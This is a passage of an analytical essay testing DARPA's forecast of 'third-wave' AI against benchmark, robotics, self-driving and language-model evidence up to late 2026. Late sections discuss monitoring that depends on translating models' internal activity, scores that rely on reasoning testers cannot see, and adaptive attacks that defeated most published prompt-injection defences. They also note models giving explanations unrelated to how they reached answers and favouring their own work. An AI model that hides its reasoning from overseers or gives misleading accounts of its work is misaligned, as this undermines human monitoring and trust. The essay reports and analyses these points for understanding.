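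The three neural networks had trained on thousands of similar animations. One predicted that the agent would return to the same place, and the other two made no clear prediction. All three predicted that an efficient agent would stay efficient, and their predictions were stronger than the babies' expectations. Stojnić and colleagues concluded that the networks lacked principles that infants possess. The evidence supports this for goals, though the babies' result in the second experiment only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

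Their other contrast is weaker. They wrote that babies, unlike the networks, expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in a new setting. But the babies showed no reliable surprise in that task on its own (p = 0.119). The claim rests on finding no difference between the babies' reactions to the two kinds of agent, and the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

The researchers also measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise across the six tasks and the babies' pattern. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical machine that showed no surprise on any task scored 0.143, closer to the babies' pattern than any of the networks, partly because the babies reacted so little in most of the tasks.

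The networks had learned only from animations of a grid world and could do no more than predict an agent's next move or the next frame, although Gothamist called them "similar to ChatGPT". Their failure is evidence about small video-prediction networks of the early 2020s. In 2021 researchers from IBM, MIT and Harvard had drawn a more careful conclusion from a similar test, that a model needs a representation of how agents plan, which it could either acquire or have built in (IBM Research, *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021*, 2021).

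### The robots of 2022

The results closest to what Walker had asked for came from robots. DARPA (2022) described three experiments that trained robots in simulation. A four-legged robot from the University of California, Berkeley walked over varied real terrain with no further training, using only data on its own movement and position. Cassie, a two-legged robot at Oregon State University, learned to walk on a treadmill for several minutes while carrying shifting loads such as sloshing liquid. Before the training, it fell immediately. A robot hand at the University of Utah picked up unfamiliar objects more than 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for existing methods, but DARPA didn't report the number of attempts.

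Walker had told Congress that machine learning struggled when the environment changed. These robots had learned through training to adjust to changes in the ground and in their loads. Their success counts against the premise that training must cover every eventuality. It fits the weaker claim that performance becomes unpredictable far from the training data, because the simulations were meant to resemble what the robots would meet. Popular Science gave the example of a robot that has stumbled over cinder blocks in simulation and can later get past a fallen log. None of the three experiments shows how such a robot would handle something quite unlike its training.

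How much of this was common sense is also debatable. DARPA used the term for Cassie's gait, but keeping one's balance under a shifting load is closer to a reflex than to knowing what an elephant can fit through. Shrobe had more in mind than this. He imagined a robot technician that could read a repair manual and fill in what it left out, as a cook who reads "put two eggs in a bowl" knows to crack them first. He said this was "way down the road". In C4ISRNET's *DARPA adding common sense to battlefield robots* (2022), he compared such machines with recruits, who already have common sense when they start specialist training.

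### Language models and the Web track

Gunning's own paper points to a problem with the librarian approach. If people rarely state the obvious, a program that learns from their writing should find little common sense there. Yet general language models, which learn by predicting missing or next words in huge amounts of text, soon did very well on the track's tests.

The SWAG question set asked which of four sentences best continued a description of an everyday event. In October 2018, the month DARPA called for proposals for Machine Common Sense (MCS), Google researchers reported that their language model BERT got about 86 percent right after training on sample questions, already above DARPA's fourth-year target of 80 percent. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute released a harder version, HellaSwag, on which BERT scored below 50 percent. In March 2023,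 while MCS was still running, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose model GPT-4 scored 95 percent on HellaSwag.

According to *Evaluating Machine Common Sense via Cloze Testing* (2022), neural language models also led elsewhere in the track by January 2022, on the institute's tests of explanation and social behaviour, and improvement usually came from adding parameters (adjustable numbers) and training examples. General language models therefore overtook the purpose-built store of knowledge originally planned, at least on the track's own tests. It is less clear whether they overtook the teams, since the rules allowed the teams to use language models too. In June 2022 DARPA reported no test scores for the Web teams, at the University of Washington and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). It said they were building a "machine-authored" knowledge base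 and a system that forecast people's actions up to 30 seconds ahead from video.

High scores on multiple-choice questions are limited evidence of common sense. A system can pick the most likely ending to a sentence without being able to explain why the others are wrong. *Context-rich evaluation of machine common sense* (2023), a paper from ISI, criticised the existing tests as narrow and designed for an earlier generation of models, because they included no follow-up questions or requests for explanation. Lee (2024), in *Does AI understand common sense?*, an article on further ISI research, reported that some language models performed like humans on common-sense tests but were not yet ready to replace people in certain language tasks. Both sets of findings are now dated, as they concern models such as BERT and GPT-3.

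### Moore's post-mortem

David Moore, the developmental psychologist who was first author of the evaluation team's paper, later gave a talk at ISI, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he called a "post-mortem evaluation" of MCS. In the abstract, he said he would discuss the weaknesses the program had exposed in AI and what controlled experiments from psychology could add to its testing. He returned to the subject in *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, a Human Centered interview released in April 2025. The introduction described language models as increasingly "intelligent" but without a baby's ability to "non-verbally generalize to novel situations without additional training".

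That standard is tougher than the Web track's, and success at answering questions doesn't meet it. But the word "non-verbally" rules out a system that works only in text, however well it generalises. The phrase "without additional training" is more interesting. The babies in the 2023 study needed only eight short animations to form an expectation about an agent in a world they had never seen, while the networks had thousands of examples and still missed the agent's goal. But the babies had also spent eleven months watching real people and objects. Moore and colleagues had acknowledged in 2022 that infants do their training out in the world, before they reach the laboratory. A fair comparison would have to count that experience too, and nobody knows how many training films it is equivalent to.

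## How the argument has held up since large language models

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, Launchbury gave a talk that used his three waves to make sense of large language models (LLMs). In the abstract, which Galois published, he complained of "many crazy claims" about the models but did not say which wave they belonged to. Developers train LLMs to predict text, then to follow instructions and reason. This method is second-wave, but ChatGPT's users were soon asking it to explain, plan and handle unfamiliar requests, which were supposed to be third-wave abilities.

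Walker discussed large language models (LLMs) as Lockheed Martin's technology chief in *The defense sector is getting a speed boost from AI, experts say*, sponsored content that the company ran on Axios, apparently in 2024. He was "most excited" about how people and machines would interact through generative AI. The company was researching whether an LLM could help commanders understand a battle while they planned it, instead of hunting through menus. Walker said such models "have to be really accurate", so the company was looking at how to put its own data into them and reduce "hallucinations", the falsehoods that LLMs present as fact.

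In May 2019 Walker defined the third wave as a partnership between humans and machines. Five years later he expected something like that partnership from systems trained on huge data sets, though he didn't mention the waves or say that he had changed his mind. Since his employer was selling AI, his worry about accuracy is better evidence of what he thought than his excitement is. Lockheed Martin (2024) quotes him as saying of AI at a conference that year, "People talk about AI being the future, it is today". He has since retired from the company and become a consultant, according to *Steven Walker* (2026), a biography from the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board, on which he now sits.

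DARPA responded to large language models by trying not to duplicate industry's work. In late 2023 an official told prospective contractors that DARPA's Information Innovation Office would not build LLMs that handle images, or look for ways to add new information to an LLM, because companies would soon do both. The official thought that some "super hard problems" would remain unsolved as models were scaled up, and that a slowdown at the leading laboratories had given the agency "a little bit of breathing space". DARPA did use companies' models in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in finding and repairing software flaws. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave contestants access to their models.

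Matt Turek, the office's deputy director, was less sure than Walker, who had called training for every eventuality "ultimately impossible". The companies were betting that larger models with more data would keep getting more intelligent, reasoning that predicting text well enough requires a model of the world the text describes. Turek told CSIS in March 2024 that this was still a hypothesis and doubted that it guaranteed human-level intelligence. But Turek also admitted being less certain about the right technical approach than at any earlier point in a long career, and wanted DARPA to fund research that would be useful whether or not the companies were right. DARPA's page on the AI Next Campaign now marks the campaign as complete.

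### A game without instructions

Walker said in 2018 that existing systems "fail miserably" at understanding their surroundings and adapting to changes. The most direct test of that claim is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe it, a game works like this:

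1. The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a list of the actions it may take.
2. It gets no rules, no list of objects and no stated goal. It has to try an action and see what changes.
3. From the changes it works out which cells form an object, what each action does and what counts as winning, and it revises these guesses as new evidence comes in.
4. The score compares the number of actions it used on each level with the number a person needed on first meeting the game. A system gets 100 percent only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

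The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. People can solve all the games, while the best models initially scored near zero.

| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 97.7% |
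| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz (2026) reports the 79 percent figure in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 97.7 percent figure without naming the setup, but the gap between the two figures indicates that the setup was adapted.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to this software. The software does make a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six once it could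 keep its reasoning. But the two settings contain no information about any game. They let the model remember what it has worked out, as the human players could. The adapted score is therefore a fair measure of whether the model can learn a new game, and the standard score shows how much it loses when it has to rely on its own notes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the LLM reduced each game to a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. Given a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and it used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is close to Launchbury's central requirement for the third wave, that a system should build explanatory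 models and use them to perceive and reason. The LLM wrote its own models, whereas in Launchbury's handwriting example a person had to supply the model of the moving hand.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, because a machine might need far more trial and error.

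Refuting Walker's strong claim requires success without retraining in many new situations that differ in kind from the training data. These results meet much of that standard. They fall short partly because the hidden test games share a format with published ones, on which companies could have trained their models. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize concedes that they lack the complexity of the real world. Not all LLMs have this ability. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on the foundation's oldest set of puzzles, which don't require exploration, but 2.55 percent on the games.

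### Learning that ends with the task

A model that masters a new game in this way is using in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the material in front of it with no change to the trained network. An LLM calculates

probability of the next word = F(text so far; W)

where W stands for all its weights. Training adjusts W. When the model is in use, W stays fixed and only the text grows. Suppose that an action has moved a red square to the left three times, and has done nothing when a grey cell stood in the way. No training example covered this game, but the record of those four attempts is now part of the text, so the model can predict that grey cells block red squares. It can do this because its training rewarded it for using clues within a document. To predict the later pages of a manual, for instance, a network has to make use of terms that the manual defined on its first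 page.

Walker's preferred name for machine learning, "machine training", still describes W accurately. In 2018 he asked Congress whether such a machine can "still give you a good answer" when its environment changes. It now often can, provided that the text contains evidence of the change.

In-context learning does not last. A model that has learned a game this way loses what it learned if somebody deletes the record of the game. Developers can save notes and supply them again later, but the notes take up room in the context, and condensing them can lose an important detail. In-context learning avoids the forgetting that DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program set out to prevent, but only because the network itself retains none of what the model learns in context.

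Keeping an LLM's weights fixed also has an advantage for the military, which would struggle to certify a machine that keeps changing. The model can adapt during a mission and then return to its tested state, although testers still cannot try every text it might read.

### Roadworks

Driverless cars are a harder test of whether training must cover "every eventuality", because nobody can list in advance everything a car might encounter on the road. Turek made the same point when comparing cars with DARPA's experimental AI fighter pilots. Physics limits what an opposing aircraft can do, while a driver may meet a falling tree or a child running into the road.

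Waymo, Google's sister company, analysed more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel up to June 2026. It found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. If Walker's premise were literally true, the cars should have crashed constantly, because in that many miles they must have met a vast number of combinations of weather, traffic and behaviour that were in no training set.

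That same month California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Construction closures are common, and a human driver would understand at once why police cars were blocking the road. Prabhakar had warned in 2016 about errors of this kind.

The safety record is also weaker evidence for machine learning alone than it looks. Waymo's cars use detailed maps and can ask remote staff for advice, and the company has more control over where they drive than an army has over where it fights. Those precautions account for part of the 82 percent.

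### What a machine expects of objects

DARPA's Machine Common Sense program began with films of possible and impossible events, and in the first tests simple networks did no better than chance when a screen hid the action. By February 2025 a network from Meta could pass that test. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, trained it on ordinary footage with parts of the picture missing. It learned to predict an abstract summary of the missing part instead of every pixel. With no built-in knowledge of objects, it picked out the impossible film about 98 percent of the time. Networks that predicted pixels scored close to chance, as did LLMs that could process video.

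Within months, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) published a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, which used more complex and realistic scenes to check whether models expect objects to persist, keep their shape, move continuously and stay solid. Most models were again at chance, while people were almost always right. Success on the simple films had not given the models a general grasp of how objects behave.

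Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, saw a wider pattern in such failures. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was nearly as good as people at judging what somebody intends, which children manage at six or seven. But it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, which children can do at about three, and larger models were no better at this than smaller ones. Luo and colleagues argued that LLMs lack core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, agents and places that infants have, and that their advanced skills are fragile because they don't rest on it. This would explain why models fail when someone slightly changes a problem. They acknowledged, however, that a mind might reach the same skills by another path, and they did not think the design of LLMs ruled out core knowledge. They proposed a second-wave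 remedy, which was to train models on a large supply of artificial examples.

All three papers tested models that are now more than a year old. The evidence from late 2026 is more favourable but less specific. ARC-AGI-3 assumes only core knowledge, so a model that beats people at it probably has some, at least for objects made of coloured cells. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 on a preliminary test of how well LLMs understand, plan and act in the real world. The company is already adding harder tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". Neither result shows whether a model would be surprised, as a baby is, by a ball that vanishes behind a screen.

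### Context, reasons and tricks

Office work depends more than games do on things nobody has written down, such as what a report is for and which findings its readers will care about. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings were important. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Still, an average of 82 percent is far from failing miserably. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they test contextual judgement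 more directly than the games do.

Explanation has made less progress than adaptation. An LLM will readily give reasons for an answer, which would have satisfied Launchbury's wish for a system that explains its answer by citing a cat's ears and fur. But those reasons may have nothing to do with how the LLM reached the answer. Turek pointed out that people also make up explanations afterwards, and that DARPA's Explainable AI program had found that users come to trust a system too much when their first experiences with it go well.

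Researchers have therefore tried to read the network itself. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team replaced full explanation as its main goal with safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was working better. The company already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A system can also adapt better when its reasoning is hidden from people. The perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on preserving reasoning that the testers cannot see, and GPT-6.2 Astra loses about 30 points when it has to carry its thinking forward in notes they can read.

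Walker's remark that "it doesn't take a lot to trick an AI system" has held up best. DARPA ran a program to defend image classifiers against doctored inputs, and passed its tools on to the Pentagon's AI office. LLMs brought a new weakness, because anyone who can write to them can try to override their instructions. Turek said in 2024 that their safeguards broke down "pretty easily". In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, though most had originally been reported to have failure rates near zero. These were research defences, and a company can add other layers of protection. But an enemy would also adapt, and a defence that stops only earlier attacks is brittle in Walker's sense.

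### Three readings of the record

One reading is that second-wave learning, at a larger scale, gained the third wave's abilities and so refuted the forecast. The best evidence for this is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.51 to 100 percent in eight months, achieved by networks that still learn by adjusting weights to reduce error. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the reasoning in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that Luo and colleagues quote. He argued that researchers should stop building in ideas about space, objects and agents, and rely on general methods that improve with more computing power. Experts who doubted such methods have been revising their forecasts, and Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

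This reading is right about the strong form of Walker's argument, since the models can handle situations that their training did not cover, but it overstates the role of scale. The models of 2026 also depend on training in reasoning, software that manages their memory, and the ability to write and run programs. Turek had expected better algorithms to be "critical", and the effect of two memory settings on the scores supports his view.

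On another reading, those additions mean that LLMs are the third wave, and that companies reached it by a route DARPA hadn't planned. Launchbury wanted to combine the first two waves, and a neural network that writes explicit rules and tests them against what it sees does this. ARC Prize comes closest to this view, without using DARPA's term, when it credits GPT-6 Astra with building "causal world models". Smaller systems are moving the same way. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's contest for open-source programs that run offline scored 72.56 percent on the games, and that the year's gains came from symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. This reading is a reasonable description of the systems, but it is too convenient as a defence of the forecast, because DARPA never said what a third-wave system would look like.

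The remaining interpretation is that LLMs gained the abilities without the reliability Walker wanted. According to Mowshowitz, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are general but uneven. Turek said the Pentagon needed AI "that we can bet our lives on", and LLMs did not meet that requirement in 2024. Craig Martell, who now has Walker's old job at Lockheed Martin, told an aerospace conference that the industry had "punted the evaluation" of its AI to the customer, Aerospace America reported. Martell said no company would deliver an F-35 and leave the buyer to find out whether it worked.

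This reading fits the evidence best, and the freeway closure, the failed defences and Epoch AI's grades all support it. Its weakness is that "reliable" needs a standard. Waymo's cars are already more reliable than the human drivers they replace when judged by injuries per mile, but not when judged by whether anyone can predict where they will fail. A commander choosing where to send a machine needs both kinds of reliability.
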